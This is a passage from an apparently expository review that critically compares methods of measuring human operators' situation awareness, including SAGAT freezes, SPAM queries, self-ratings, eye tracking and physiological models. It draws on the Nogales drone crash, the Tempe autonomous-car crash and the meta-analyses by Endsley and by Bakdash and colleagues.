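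These percentages describe reports that pilots, controllers and others submit voluntarily and confidentially. The system offers some protection from penalties, which encourages people to admit errors, but they can report only the errors they noticed. A pilot who missed an altitude change and then saw it on the altimeter can easily describe the error, but one who failed to think far enough ahead, and was saved when the other aircraft turned, may never know that anything went wrong.

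Differences in reporting rates could greatly distort the percentages. If pilots made 1,000 errors of perception and 1,000 of projection, but reported 30 per cent of the first and 5 per cent of the second, the database would hold 300 perception errors and 50 projection errors. Perception would then account for 86 per cent of these reports, even though the two kinds of error were equally common. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the 3 per cent figure for projection is weak evidence that operators rarely fail to predict.

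The search term also excludes reports that describe the same kind of mistake without using the phrase "situational awareness." A pilot who uses the phrase has already diagnosed the problem, and may have learned the phrase in a training course that taught it with examples of missed instruments.

The coding also depends on whether the analyst counts the consequences of an error as separate errors. For the Nogales accident, an analyst could count a missed warning, a misunderstood descent and a false prediction, which puts one error at each of the three levels. An analyst could also count only the missed warning and treat the other two as its consequences, which leaves a single error of perception. Coders who tend to count only the earliest failure will find few errors of projection, even if pilots make many.

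The reports also depend on the reporter's memory and candour. In a voluntary database, the Tempe operator's account of what she was looking at would have gone unchallenged, and an analyst would have concluded that the tablet had drawn her eyes from the road. Only the tablet's log contradicted her account. The analysis covers aircraft crews of the 1990s, who could hear their engines and feel their aircraft descend. Remote operators perceive only what the link delivers, so a larger share of their errors probably involves information that was unavailable.

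### Does an accident show that awareness was lost?

In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), the psychologist John Flach warned against circular reasoning, in which investigators conclude from an operator's wrong response that the operator lost awareness, then explain the response by the loss of awareness. This explanation would fit any accident, so it does not show why a particular one happened. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism to other popular labels, including complacency. They argued that such terms rename the behaviour without explaining what produced it.

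Dekker has also stressed the effect of hindsight. Investigators know which signals turned out to matter, so knowledge the operator never had looks to them like awareness the operator lost. The operator may have had sensible reasons to look elsewhere. On this view, the useful question is why the operator's actions made sense at the time.

Both accident reports include evidence that hindsight could distort. When the instructor reached the Nogales ground station, he looked at the console and immediately said the controls were in the wrong position. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues at MIT, cites this in support of the NTSB's view that his absence contributed to the crash. But the pilot had just told him what had happened, so he was looking for a mistake, while the pilot had been trying to keep a drone in the air. In Tempe, a police officer drove the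 car towards the site at 5 mph to find out how far away a pedestrian was visible, and saw a colleague standing there from 194 metres. The test shows that nothing blocked the view, but the officer knew someone would be in the road. A driver going 44 mph and expecting an empty road would notice a person later.

Investigators can also draw different causes from the same facts, depending on the categories they use. The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, with the lockups and poor supervision as contributing factors. Carrigan and colleagues sorted the errors by organisational level and gave more weight to incomplete training, weak oversight and a backup system that shut off when the engine stopped. They described the pilot's own error as mode confusion, because the console was in a different state from the one he assumed.

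Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and his co-authors in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, that many experiments link it to particular causes, and that poor awareness and high workload call for different remedies. The definition of situation awareness also doesn't imply that the operator is at fault. The Nogales pilot's failure to see an engine warning is a reason to improve the warning, and the NTSB recommended that the manufacturer provide distinct alerts in order of urgency.

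This reply works for experiments, including those that use SAGAT, because researchers record what operators know before anyone sees the outcome. Accident reports have no such record, so the reply doesn't automatically apply to them. A claim about an accident avoids the circularity Flach described only to the extent that it rests on evidence that would exist even if nobody had crashed.

The three cases differ considerably on this test. In the Tempe case, video shows where the operator was looking for the whole trip, including long stretches when nothing went wrong, so the finding that she did not see the pedestrian does not depend on the collision. The NTSB's claim that the distraction was a typical effect of complacency is weaker. The NTSB defines complacency as poor monitoring that usually results from automation that seldom fails. Her poor monitoring is the evidence for her complacency,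 so complacency can't also explain it. Cameras had filmed her shifts, so Uber could have checked whether she watched the road less over the months, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Their occasional checks had caught 18 other operators using phones in the year before the crash.

The best evidence of what the pilot believed at Nogales is that he cut the link, which makes sense only if he thought the console was dead and the drone could still climb. The technician's recollection is consistent with this. But both men spoke after the crash, and neither account shows whether the pilot saw the engine warning and dismissed it or never saw it. There is no evidence of what individual staff in San Francisco knew, and inferring from the stopped cars that they lost awareness would be the reasoning that Flach criticised.

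Investigators could strengthen their inferences by comparing crashes with cases that ended well, which an archive of crashes alone does not allow. The NTSB noted that in July 2004, the crew of a US Coast Guard drone very similar to the Predator B switched consoles and shut off the fuel in the same way, but restarted the engine. If that crew had a display of engine data, or a second pilot in the other seat, the comparison would point to a cause.

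### How the emergencies compare with SAGAT's rules

SAGAT could in principle supply the record that investigators lack. The table compares each emergency with Endsley's rules, assuming three random freezes in a 15-minute window, as in the earlier calculations.

| | Time available | Random freezes falling in it, on average | Most freezes allowed, a minute apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales, from the switch to the loss of all data | 126 seconds | 0.42 | 3 |
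| Tempe, from first detection to impact | 5.6 seconds | 0.02 | 1 |
| San Francisco, peak of the outage | 11 hours | 3 | No practical limit |

A freeze would be most informative in the Nogales case. If researchers recreated it and stopped the simulation 20 seconds after the switch, they could learn whether pilots had missed the engine warning or had seen it and misread it, which the investigation never established. But the freeze would have to end the trial, because a two-minute stop would last as long as the whole emergency and might well give the pilot time to remember the lever. Asking "Is the engine running?" would reveal that it had stopped, and asking "Why is the drone losing height?" would reveal the descent to a pilot who had missed it. Researchers could instead ask which systems on the drone were working normally.

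A randomly timed SAGAT freeze would fall within the Tempe emergency in about one trial in 54. An experimenter could instead choose the moment, for instance as the car leaves the curve, and ask participants what is on the road ahead. But their answers would measure the awareness of people who had agreed to watch the road for a study, and the problem in Tempe was that the operator had stopped watching it.

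The San Francisco outage raises a different problem. It lasted long enough for many freezes, but the cars kept working at first and the queue grew over several hours, so a 20-minute trial would miss the change from calm to crisis. A simulation as long as Halden's two-hour reactor scenarios, with the outage sped up, could cover both. During each freeze, researchers would then have to either stop the incoming requests, which removes the pressure they want to study, or let the queue grow while staff answer questions, which makes the emergency worse. The queries would also have to cover more than the single car on the screen, such as how many cars are waiting, whether the requests share a cause, and whether the queue will be longer in ten minutes.

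## Measures that do not stop the task

Researchers can avoid the problems of freezing the task by leaving it running. They can question operators as they work, ask them to rate their own awareness, record where they look or how their bodies react, or introduce an event and observe how they respond. Stress can distort all of these measures.

### Questions with the displays on

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) began with a study of chess players. According to Zhang (2016), in *The Effect of Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM) on Air Traffic Control*, the psychologist Francis Durso and his team had experts, intermediate players and novices watch games between computers. The team asked them about current and future positions, sometimes with the pieces in view and sometimes after removing them. Answers given with the pieces in view, especially the time players took to answer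 correctly, best distinguished the three levels of skill.

Durso reasoned that good awareness often means knowing where to find a fact. An air traffic controller does not need to remember an aircraft's callsign if she can find it on the radar at once. In the drone example, a supervisor who remembers drone 7's battery level answers immediately, one who knows which row of the status board to read takes a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search. Operators therefore get credit under SPAM for knowing where to find information on the display, but not under SAGAT.

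The researcher sends a "ready" signal or rings the operator's phone. The operator accepts when she has time, and the researcher then asks the question. The delay before she accepts roughly indicates her workload, and the time she takes to answer measures her awareness.

The ready signal avoids interrupting operators at the worst moment, but it also lets them choose when to be tested. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999), air traffic controllers took almost ten seconds to answer the phone and another four to answer the question. In those fourteen seconds, a drone that has lost its signal and is drifting at half a metre per second towards glass eight metres away would cover seven metres. A sensible supervisor will let the phone ring until the drone is safe, so she will hear the question only after she has regained control of the situation.

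Suppose an operator is asked questions by phone and can postpone a call. She can answer 90 per cent of questions in calm periods and 50 per cent during emergencies, which take up a fifth of her time, so her true average is 82 per cent. If she postpones three-quarters of the emergency questions until things are calm, her score will be 88 per cent, and only 5 per cent of her answers will be given during an emergency. Researchers can reduce this bias by logging when each call began and reporting postponed calls separately, but they can't recover what she knew when a postponed call came in.

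Zhang tested whether the questions also disturb the work. Student air traffic controllers ran realistic simulations with and without SPAM. Their workload ratings tended to be higher with SPAM, but not significantly. Based on the number of commands they issued, Zhang judged that they performed worse just after a question than just before it, and worse than over the same period without questions. The number of commands is only an indirect measure of performance, but Strybel, who also studies air traffic control, reports that some other experiments found lower performance and higher workload with this kind of questioning.

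The questions can also alert operators to emergencies they haven't noticed. A supervisor who is asked which drones have lost their signal can look at the board, see that drone 4 has, and act on it straight away.

Stress also makes response times harder to interpret. Keinan's students answered hastily under the threat of electric shocks, and stressed operators might do the same with SPAM questions. If calm supervisors take four seconds and get 90 per cent right, while stressed ones take three seconds and get 65 per cent right, a researcher who looked only at the times would conclude that stress had improved awareness. Using only the times of correct answers doesn't fully solve this, because a quick guess between two options is right half the time.

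### Four methods, twelve controllers

Durso and colleagues compared SPAM with SAGAT, SART and planted errors in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Twelve instructors, with an average of 19 years in air traffic control, each ran five half-hour simulations. One simulation used SPAM, one used SAGAT and one used SART, and the researchers varied which of these methods went with which traffic. The other two contained planted errors.

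For both SPAM and SAGAT, the controllers answered six questions, three about the present and three about the future, each with two possible answers. The researchers used a reduced form of SAGAT, asking one question at each freeze, at a moment they had chosen beforehand. The controllers also filled in the SART scales during freezes, rather than after the task as is usual.

Durso and colleagues measured performance in two ways. An expert watched the controllers and marked unsatisfactory work in 27 categories. He also counted the actions each controller still had to take at the end to move every aircraft out of the sector; fewer actions meant more efficient control. The two measures were hardly related. The table shows how much of the variation in performance each method accounted for, together with any workload ratings that improved the prediction.

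| Method | Expert's evaluation | Actions still to be taken |
|---|---|---|
| SART | 35% | 27% |
| SAGAT | 14% | 74% |
| SPAM | 53% | 13% |
| Planted errors, controller working alone | 69% | 29% (workload rating only) |

No method was best on both measures, and the percentages are unreliable. Durso and colleagues added predictors to each statistical model one at a time and kept any with a p-value below 0.15. SAGAT had eight candidate predictors, six from workload scales and two from different kinds of question. If all eight had been unrelated to performance and to each other, there would have been a 73 per cent chance of keeping at least one. The workload scales were closely related, which lowers that chance, but with twelve people even the 74 per cent for SAGAT might shrink a great deal in a new sample. The next section covers pooled comparisons of SPAM and SAGAT, which include many more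 people.

Controllers who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions left at the end, but those who correctly answered more about the present had more left. Four controllers who were good on the present and poor on the future had 24 actions left on average, while two with the opposite pattern had eight. Durso and colleagues suspect that some controllers attend to the present at the expense of the future. Two people are very thin evidence for that, but if a drone study asked mostly about current battery levels and positions, its highest scorers might be the supervisors who plan least.

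### Self-ratings

SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks operators to rate their own awareness. Its ten scales fall into three groups: the demand on the operator's attention, the supply of attention she has available, and her understanding of the situation. Researchers usually combine them into one score:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

If a supervisor's ratings total 15 for understanding, 10 for demand and 20 for supply, her score is 25. If a fault then raises her demand rating to 16 and her other ratings stay the same, her score falls to 19, although she reports understanding the situation as well as before. Stress can also raise the score, because an alarmed supervisor who concentrates hard on one drone may rate her supply of attention higher.

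Because demand is part of the score, SART will tend to fall as workload rises even if awareness doesn't change. In *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had thirty young adults watch five insect-like shapes move around a grid. The shapes then vanished, and participants had to say where they had been, which was which and where one of them was heading. People who rated their workload higher had lower SART scores (a correlation of −0.435). They were also worse at identifying the shapes and predicting their direction, so the SART formula doesn't fully explain the link. But because everyone did the same task, it is unclear whether high workload reduced awareness or people who were worse at the task found it more demanding.

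The more basic problem is that operators can't rate what they don't know they have missed. A supervisor who trusts an out-of-date map icon will rate her understanding of drone 4 highly, and so will a colleague who knows exactly where the drone is. The controllers in the study by Durso and colleagues rated their understanding at an average of 44 out of 51 and their situation awareness at 45. The two ratings correlated at 0.88, so the controllers evidently saw little difference between them. Those who rated their understanding higher had more actions left to take at the end.

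Operators normally fill in SART after the trial, so a single rating of a 20-minute trial covers both the sixteen seconds when a drone was drifting and the long stretches when nothing happened. Researchers could at least separate the two by asking for a rating immediately after each emergency.

Self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence. Researchers can set them beside the answers to factual questions to see whether stress makes supervisors overconfident.

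### Where the eyes go

An eye tracker records continuously, without asking operators questions or relying on their memory. De Winter and colleagues raised six objections to SAGAT, including its interruptions and its reliance on memory, and proposed eye tracking as a replacement. They cite a study by Moore and Gugerty (2010) in which air traffic controllers who spent more time looking at important aircraft performed better and scored higher on SAGAT.

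In their own experiment, de Winter and colleagues analysed data from 86 students at a technical university in the Netherlands. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. The pointers moved at random, some slowly and some quickly, and the student pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line on its dial. After each video, the screen went blank and the student drew the six pointer positions on paper, then named the dial whose pointer had crossed its line last and the one whose pointer would cross next.

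The researchers calculated three scores for each student:

- **Performance** was the share of crossings for which the student pressed the bar within half a second of the crossing.
- **Visual sampling** was the share of crossings for which the student looked at the right dial within half a second of the crossing.
- **The freeze score** was the share of pointers that the student drew on the correct side of the line, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

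Across students, visual sampling correlated with performance at 0.78, while the freeze score correlated at only 0.20. On average, students drew 57.7 per cent of the pointers on the correct side and rated their confidence at 4 out of 10. They named the next dial correctly 17.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing.

The comparison was not entirely fair to SAGAT. The screen went blank at fixed intervals, which broke Endsley's rule about random timing, but this probably raised the freeze scores because students could memorise the dials as the 90 seconds ran out. The dials were a bigger problem because their random movements meant nothing, so students had nothing to understand and could not predict which pointer would cross next. De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably score higher in a meaningful task, but point out that SAGAT studies often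 ask equally simple questions, such as where an aircraft was.

The freeze score was also based on far less data. Each student gave 42 answers about pointer positions, compared with about 600 crossings for the visual sampling score. With 57.7 per cent of answers correct, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points between students. The actual standard deviation was 8.6, so if the answers were independent, only about a fifth of the variance (1 − 7.6²/8.6²) reflected lasting differences between students. Correcting for this raises the correlation with performance from 0.20 to about 0.43, which is no longer negligible but still well below 0.78.

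Visual sampling had a further advantage, because the researchers calculated it from the same crossings and one-second windows as performance. Students could hardly respond to a crossing they hadn't looked at, so the score measured a step in the task itself. De Winter and colleagues criticise some high SAGAT correlations for comparing measures that are too alike, and their own result is open to a similar criticism.

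The space bar didn't show which dial a student was responding to, either. With nearly one crossing a second, a press at a random moment would fall within half a second of some crossing about 60 per cent of the time. This may be why students got credit for 28 per cent of the crossings on dials they weren't looking at.

The experiment also shows the limits of eye tracking. Students failed to press the bar for 39 per cent of the crossings where they had looked at the right dial at about the right time. Some may have looked away just before the pointer crossed, or pressed too late. Others may have looked at the dial without taking in what it showed, as also happens when drivers hit things they were looking straight at.

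Eye tracking is more reliable for showing that an operator missed something than for showing that the operator understood it. In the Tempe crash, video of the operator's eyes showed that she had not seen the pedestrian until the last second. If she had been watching the road, the video would not have shown whether she understood that the figure ahead was about to step into the car's path. Likewise, a drone supervisor can look straight at an out-of-date map icon and understand nothing about the emergency.

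Researchers also have to decide what the operator should be looking at. This is easy when the task is to count crossings, but a drone supervisor's priorities change when something goes wrong. De Winter and colleagues point to a model by Christopher Wickens and colleagues that uses four factors to predict where people look: how fast an area changes, how conspicuous it is, how far the eyes must travel to reach it, and how much it matters. How much an area matters is the hardest factor to specify for an emergency nobody has seen before.

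Attentional narrowing under stress should be easy to see in eye-tracking data, but a supervisor of several drones may be right to watch only one for a while. Her gaze record is therefore evidence of a problem only if researchers decided beforehand how long she could safely ignore the others.

### Predicting awareness from bodily signals

Some researchers want to estimate awareness from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, without asking operators anything, so that a machine could detect when its operator has lost track of the situation. They record these signals while people do a task, and test the same people's awareness with questions. Then they fit a statistical model that predicts the test scores from the signals, and check it on data they held back.

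Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used six kinds of sensor to predict situation awareness. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) Thirty-one people, most of them not pilots, ran a NASA simulation in which they monitored warning lights, an autopilot, radio messages and fuel tanks for 24 minutes. The simulation froze twelve times at unpredictable moments, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions. The sensors recorded electrical brain activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating.

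Smith and colleagues judged the predictions by a figure called Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

A Q² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average score every time. The first model reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. A second version, which combined separate predictions from each sensor, reached 0.41 for the total score. EEG and eye tracking contributed most, and a model with only those two reached 0.48 for the total score.

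A Q² of 0.41 only reduces the typical error from 1 standard deviation to 0.77 (√0.59). Smith and colleagues say that the signals contain real information about awareness, but that predictions of this quality may not yet be useful in operation.

The testing method may also have overstated the models' accuracy. To reduce noise, Smith and colleagues averaged each score over three consecutive trials, so neighbouring scores share two of their three trials. They then held back a fifth of the data at a time for testing, and each fifth included scores from every participant. For most of the scores it had to predict, a model had therefore probably already been fitted to other scores from the same person, including overlapping ones. Its accuracy could have come partly from differences between people's usual scores. They did check candidate models by leaving out one person at a time, but the Q² figures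 come from the tests on fifths of the data. Models fitted to shuffled scores did much worse, but shuffling also breaks the link between people and their usual scores, so this result doesn't show whether the models relied on that link.

The averaging also makes the measure unsuitable for short emergencies, because a sixteen-second lapse is 4 per cent of the roughly six minutes of work in three trials.

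Even a model with a perfect Q² would predict only what people answer after a freeze. If stress impaired supervisors' recall but not their awareness, a model fitted to their scores would wrongly give low awareness scores to fully aware supervisors who showed bodily signs of stress, such as a racing heart. More data from freezes would not correct this.

Workload causes a similar problem. Half of the trials in the NASA simulation had twice as many events as the others, and busier trials probably changed both the signals and the scores. A model could then predict lower awareness just by detecting that the participant was busy. Awareness and workload were also hard to separate in the study by Xiao and colleagues, who recorded EEG and eye movements in thirty participants. Lower SART scores went with faster and more variable eye movements, while higher workload went with weaker brain waves of certain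 frequencies at the front of the head. But of the 108 EEG measures they calculated across brain regions and stages of the task, only one differed significantly between people with high and low SART scores. If they tested all 108, they should expect about five significant differences by chance alone. They also took the measurements while participants were answering questions about shapes that had already vanished, so the eye movements may reflect the effort of remembering more than the way people had watched the shapes.

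The study closest to drone supervision, *A Bio-Inspired Physiological–Behavioral Fusion Method for Human-Factor Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), monitored four operators of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats at a Chinese port, but did not measure their awareness. Sensors in a seat cushion recorded heartbeat and breathing, a wearable device measured sweating, and the control system logged response delays, errors and deviations from the planned route. Using about 30 hours of data, the study's model classified the operators' states as normal, fatigue, stress or abnormal operation with 92 per cent accuracy. It mistook about 6 per cent of the fatigue cases for stress, and about as many the other way round.

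The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Zhang and colleagues used a different kind of task to bring out each state, such as sudden alarms for stress and long, repetitive monitoring for fatigue. The model may therefore partly have recognised the task. Two experts assigned the final labels without seeing the physiological data, but they judged abnormal operation from wrong commands and route deviations, and the model's inputs also included errors and route deviations. The researchers tested the model on operators it hadn't been trained on, but with only four operators divided into three groups, the test group can't have contained more than two people. Repeating the analysis 250 times can't make up for that, because every run used the same people.

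A port would also have to tolerate false alarms. The model labelled 4.8 per cent of normal readings as a problem, so with a reading every ten seconds, an operator who was fine throughout an eight-hour shift would trigger about 139 false warnings. At most two readings would fall within a sixteen-second emergency. Even a correct report that a supervisor was stressed wouldn't show whether she knew where drone 4 was.

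### Planted events

Researchers can also test awareness by staging an event that only an operator who is following the situation will notice and deal with. Woods and Sarter had called for such events, and Durso and colleagues built them into two of their simulations. In one, people playing the pilots repeated instructions wrongly, failed to follow or acknowledge them, or reported the wrong altitude. In the other, the controller worked with an assistant who also made mistakes, such as entering a wrong route into the computer. Observers timed how long each controller took to correct each error.

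The controllers, all experienced instructors, caught 50 per cent of the errors when working alone and 54 per cent with the assistant. Those who did well in one simulation did not tend to do well in the other (a correlation of −0.18). This is not surprising with only four scored errors in each, since a controller with an even chance of catching each error will catch one or none 31 per cent of the time and three or four just as often.

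Controllers who caught more errors got better evaluations from the expert. But the expert had helped design those errors and judged the controllers in the same simulation, so he may have marked them down for the errors they missed. Error detection did not help predict how many actions were left at the end. Durso and colleagues suggest that detecting an error depends on attention to the present, since an error can be noticed as soon as someone makes it.

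Controllers who were slow to answer the phone in the SPAM simulation also caught more errors with the assistant. If that result is reliable, some controllers let the phone ring because they were watching the traffic closely, and researchers who treat a slow answer as a sign of overload will misjudge them.

Planted events suit short emergencies because the task continues and the operator stays under pressure. De Winter and colleagues object that measuring awareness through performance is circular, since awareness is supposed to explain performance. They add that supervisors of automated systems act too seldom to provide much data. A planted event gives the supervisor a reason to act, but the measure is still circular unless her action shows something specific about what she understood.

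In the drone study, two events could begin with the same sideways movement. In one, a gust pushes a drone and the autopilot corrects it, so the supervisor should leave it alone. In the other, the drone has lost its satellite signal and she has to steer it by camera. A supervisor who takes control both times may be reacting only to the movement, but one who takes control only after the signal loss has told the two events apart. Levendovics and colleagues penalised drivers for unnecessary braking for the same purpose. Even then, some correct responses will come from habit, as they did for one of Sarter and Woods's pilots.

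A second event can test for narrowing of attention. While the supervisor is saving drone 4, drone 8 could report a failing battery that leaves it two minutes of flight. If she does nothing for the first sixteen seconds, she may have missed the warning or sensibly put off responding. An eye tracker would help tell which, because if she never looked at the warning and it made no sound, she almost certainly missed it. If she looked and did nothing, asking her about it as soon as the trial ends could show whether she understood it.

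A test of projection needs an event whose consequence lies in the future. Researchers could change one drone's route so that it will collide with another in 90 seconds, with no alert until ten seconds before the collision. A supervisor who reroutes a drone after 20 seconds has predicted the conflict, and one who waits for the alert probably has not. Each event yields only one observation per person, and supervisors who meet several in an hour will start looking for the next. If 30 supervisors each faced one signal loss, one battery failure and one crossing route, in random order and spread over a long session, researchers would have 30 observations of each.

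## What the pooled studies say about SAGAT's validity

Durso and colleagues tried SAGAT, SPAM and SART on the same twelve controllers, too few to show which measure works best. Endsley pooled 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021. A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes across studies, but for most of her comparisons Endsley counted how many studies found an effect.

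### Counting the differences that SAGAT detected

Endsley looked for experiments in which theory predicted that awareness would differ between conditions, for example because one group had a better display, less automation or more experience. Sensitivity is the share of these experiments in which the measure detected the predicted difference.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected a predicted difference | 85.5% (of 152) | 64% |
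| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance, leaving out non-significant results | 0.46 | 0.41 |

SAGAT's sensitivity did not depend on the field of work or the participants' experience. It was 94 per cent in the 64 studies that Endsley judged to have used the method as she intended, with freezes during the scenario, a separate analysis of each level or query, and enough participants.

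Subtraction from the pooled totals implies that the other 88 studies detected the difference about 80 per cent of the time. Correct use of the freezes may explain part of the gap between 80 and 94 per cent, but some of the gap would appear with any measure, because studies with larger samples detect more differences and researchers who analyse each query separately have more chances to find one.

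Those extra chances matter because Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was significant, as Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. The air traffic experiment with the new radar display found a significant difference on one of 19 SAGAT measures. Under this rule, it would count as much as an experiment that found a difference on all 19. Even if the two displays had been equally good, there would have been a 38 per cent chance that at least one test significantly favoured the new display, assuming the 19 tests were independent.

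When SAGAT finds no difference between an old status board and a new one, the result is also hard to interpret, because SAGAT may have missed an improvement or the new board may be no better. Endsley's count treats every such result as a failure of the measure, which may understate SAGAT's sensitivity. But the count doesn't penalize false alarms, so a measure that reported a difference in every experiment would score 100 per cent. To find the rate of false alarms, researchers would have to compare two identical displays many times, which they have little reason to do.

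Researchers are also more likely to publish a significant result. If SAGAT detected the predicted difference in 60 of 100 experiments, and researchers published every detection but only a quarter of the failures, the literature would contain 60 detections and ten failures. A reviewer would then calculate a sensitivity of 86 per cent, almost exactly Endsley's 85.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real publication rates. The same bias presumably inflates SPAM's score, so it casts more doubt on Endsley's figure than on SAGAT's advantage over SPAM. However, researchers mostly used the two methods in different experiments, and those using SPAM may have had smaller samples or subtler differences to detect.

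Endsley invented SAGAT, and she also judged which studies had used it properly. Bakdash and colleagues found no clear rules for including or excluding studies, and had trouble reproducing some of her figures from her own data. Other people applying written rules to the same studies might get a different percentage, though neither problem implies that she deliberately favoured her method. The experiments came from many research groups. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon and colleagues compared a freeze method with self-ratings and an interview-based method, and concluded that the results supported the freeze method and cast doubt on the other two. The three sets of scores did not correlate significantly, so the methods apparently measured different things.

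### Eleven studies without harm

If SAGAT and SPAM were equally disruptive, a split as uneven as 0 of 11 against 6 of 15 would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that SPAM interferes more, provided the studies were otherwise similar. It is weaker evidence that SAGAT does not interfere at all, because Endsley counted non-significant results as no effect.

Suppose freezing causes moderate harm, and each of the eleven studies had a one-in-five chance of detecting it, roughly the same as Endsley's experiment with six fighter pilots. There would be a 9 per cent chance that none of the eleven detected the harm. If each study had only a one-in-ten chance, that figure would rise to 31 per cent.

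The studies also measured performance and workload, but a freeze could change what operators attend to without affecting either. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, calls for more research on this. It also mentions a construction study that found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT, and reports that some participants complained that the freezes disrupted their work.

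Endsley found no support across studies for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which counts against the objection that SAGAT mainly rewards a good memory. SPAM scores, by contrast, were sometimes related to workload.

### Whether high scorers perform better

Endsley also examined whether people who score well on awareness measures perform better. She gave a paper one point if at least one awareness score correlated significantly with at least one measure of performance, and half a point if the best result was marginal. She averaged only the significant and marginal correlations.

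Her reason was that not all awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. That is true, since a supervisor who knows all the battery levels will not necessarily collect more photographs. But Endsley used the results to decide which pairs were relevant, so a query that should have predicted collisions but did not would drop out of the average along with the queries unrelated to collisions.

Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the average using all 241 correlations in 38 of the 46 papers Endsley had pooled. Endsley had excluded just over half of these correlations because they failed her significance test, and including them lowered the average from 0.46 to 0.29. The typical study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach 0.34 to be significant by Endsley's criterion and 0.27 to be marginal. Her method therefore could not have produced a low average from studies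 of this size. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* uses simulations to examine this problem and warns that published effects from small studies are likely to be exaggerated for the same reason.

The points for predicting performance have a similar flaw. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of finding it significant in one test. The typical paper reported three correlations. If they were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

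1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79

Most papers would therefore earn a full point even though the correlation is modest and most individual tests miss it.

The recalculated average may still be too high. In 14 of the papers, researchers tested another 139 correlations but did not report their values, usually because they were not significant. If these averaged 0.10 and every correlation counted equally, the overall average would fall to about 0.22. Ten papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One reported a correlation of 0.32 as significant using a test that would require 54 participants, but it had only ten. With one pair of scores for each participant, that correlation is far from significant.

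Because the critique covered only papers that Endsley had chosen, the same group also did its own literature search. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) collected 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. A preliminary version, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (2020), found 0.24 in 38 papers, so doubling the number of papers hardly changed the estimate.

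A correlation of 0.26 means that awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. About 58 per cent of supervisors with above-average awareness would also perform above average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The results varied so much that Bakdash and colleagues put the plausible range for an individual effect at −0.15 to 0.60. A new drone study could therefore find a strong link or none without contradicting the earlier ones.

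### How both results can be true

SAGAT can detect differences reliably and still predict performance poorly. To illustrate the first point, in a hypothetical experiment thirty supervisors use an old status board and average 50 per cent on SAGAT, while another thirty use a new board and average 70 per cent. Individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The experiment would have a 97 per cent chance of finding a significant difference between the boards, which would count as evidence of SAGAT's sensitivity.

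Within each group, the supervisors also differ in flying skill, reaction speed and luck, and the correlation between their SAGAT scores and the number of drones they save is only 0.26. With 30 people, a correlation of this size has a 28 per cent chance of being significant. The same experiment would therefore probably show that SAGAT is sensitive, but not that it predicts performance. Cummings and Guerlain got a similar result with missile operators.

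A designer can therefore use SAGAT to find out whether supervisors know more with the new board, but must measure separately whether they save more drones. If the link between awareness and performance is entirely causal, and rescue times have a standard deviation of four seconds, a board that raised awareness by one standard deviation would speed up the average rescue by about one second. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that better awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that major theories of situation awareness may need revision.

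Almost any positive correlation, including 0.26, is compatible with Endsley's view that awareness only raises the odds of good performance, which is why Bakdash and colleagues worry that nobody could refute the theory. Researchers could make it testable by stating in advance which queries should predict which outcome, and how strongly. For example, knowing the drones' distances from the wall should predict collisions better than knowing which side of the tower still needs photographs.

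The average correlation of 0.26 may be too low for pairs in which the query is relevant to the measure of performance. If half of the 678 effects came from such well-matched pairs, with an average correlation of 0.45, and the rest came from poorly matched pairs, with an average of 0.07, the overall average would be 0.26. This would also help explain why the results vary so much. Checking it would require people who had not seen the results to judge how relevant each query was to each measure of performance. Endsley's average leaves out relevant pairs in which the query failed to predict performance, and Bakdash and colleagues' average may include irrelevant pairs, so neither is the average for all relevant pairs, which is the figure a designer would want.

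Errors of measurement also weaken correlations. If a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of awareness score × reliability of performance score)

With reliabilities of 0.5 for SAGAT and 0.7 for performance, a true correlation of 0.44 between them would appear as 0.26. Researchers cannot correct for this across the pooled studies as a whole, because few have measured SAGAT's reliability.

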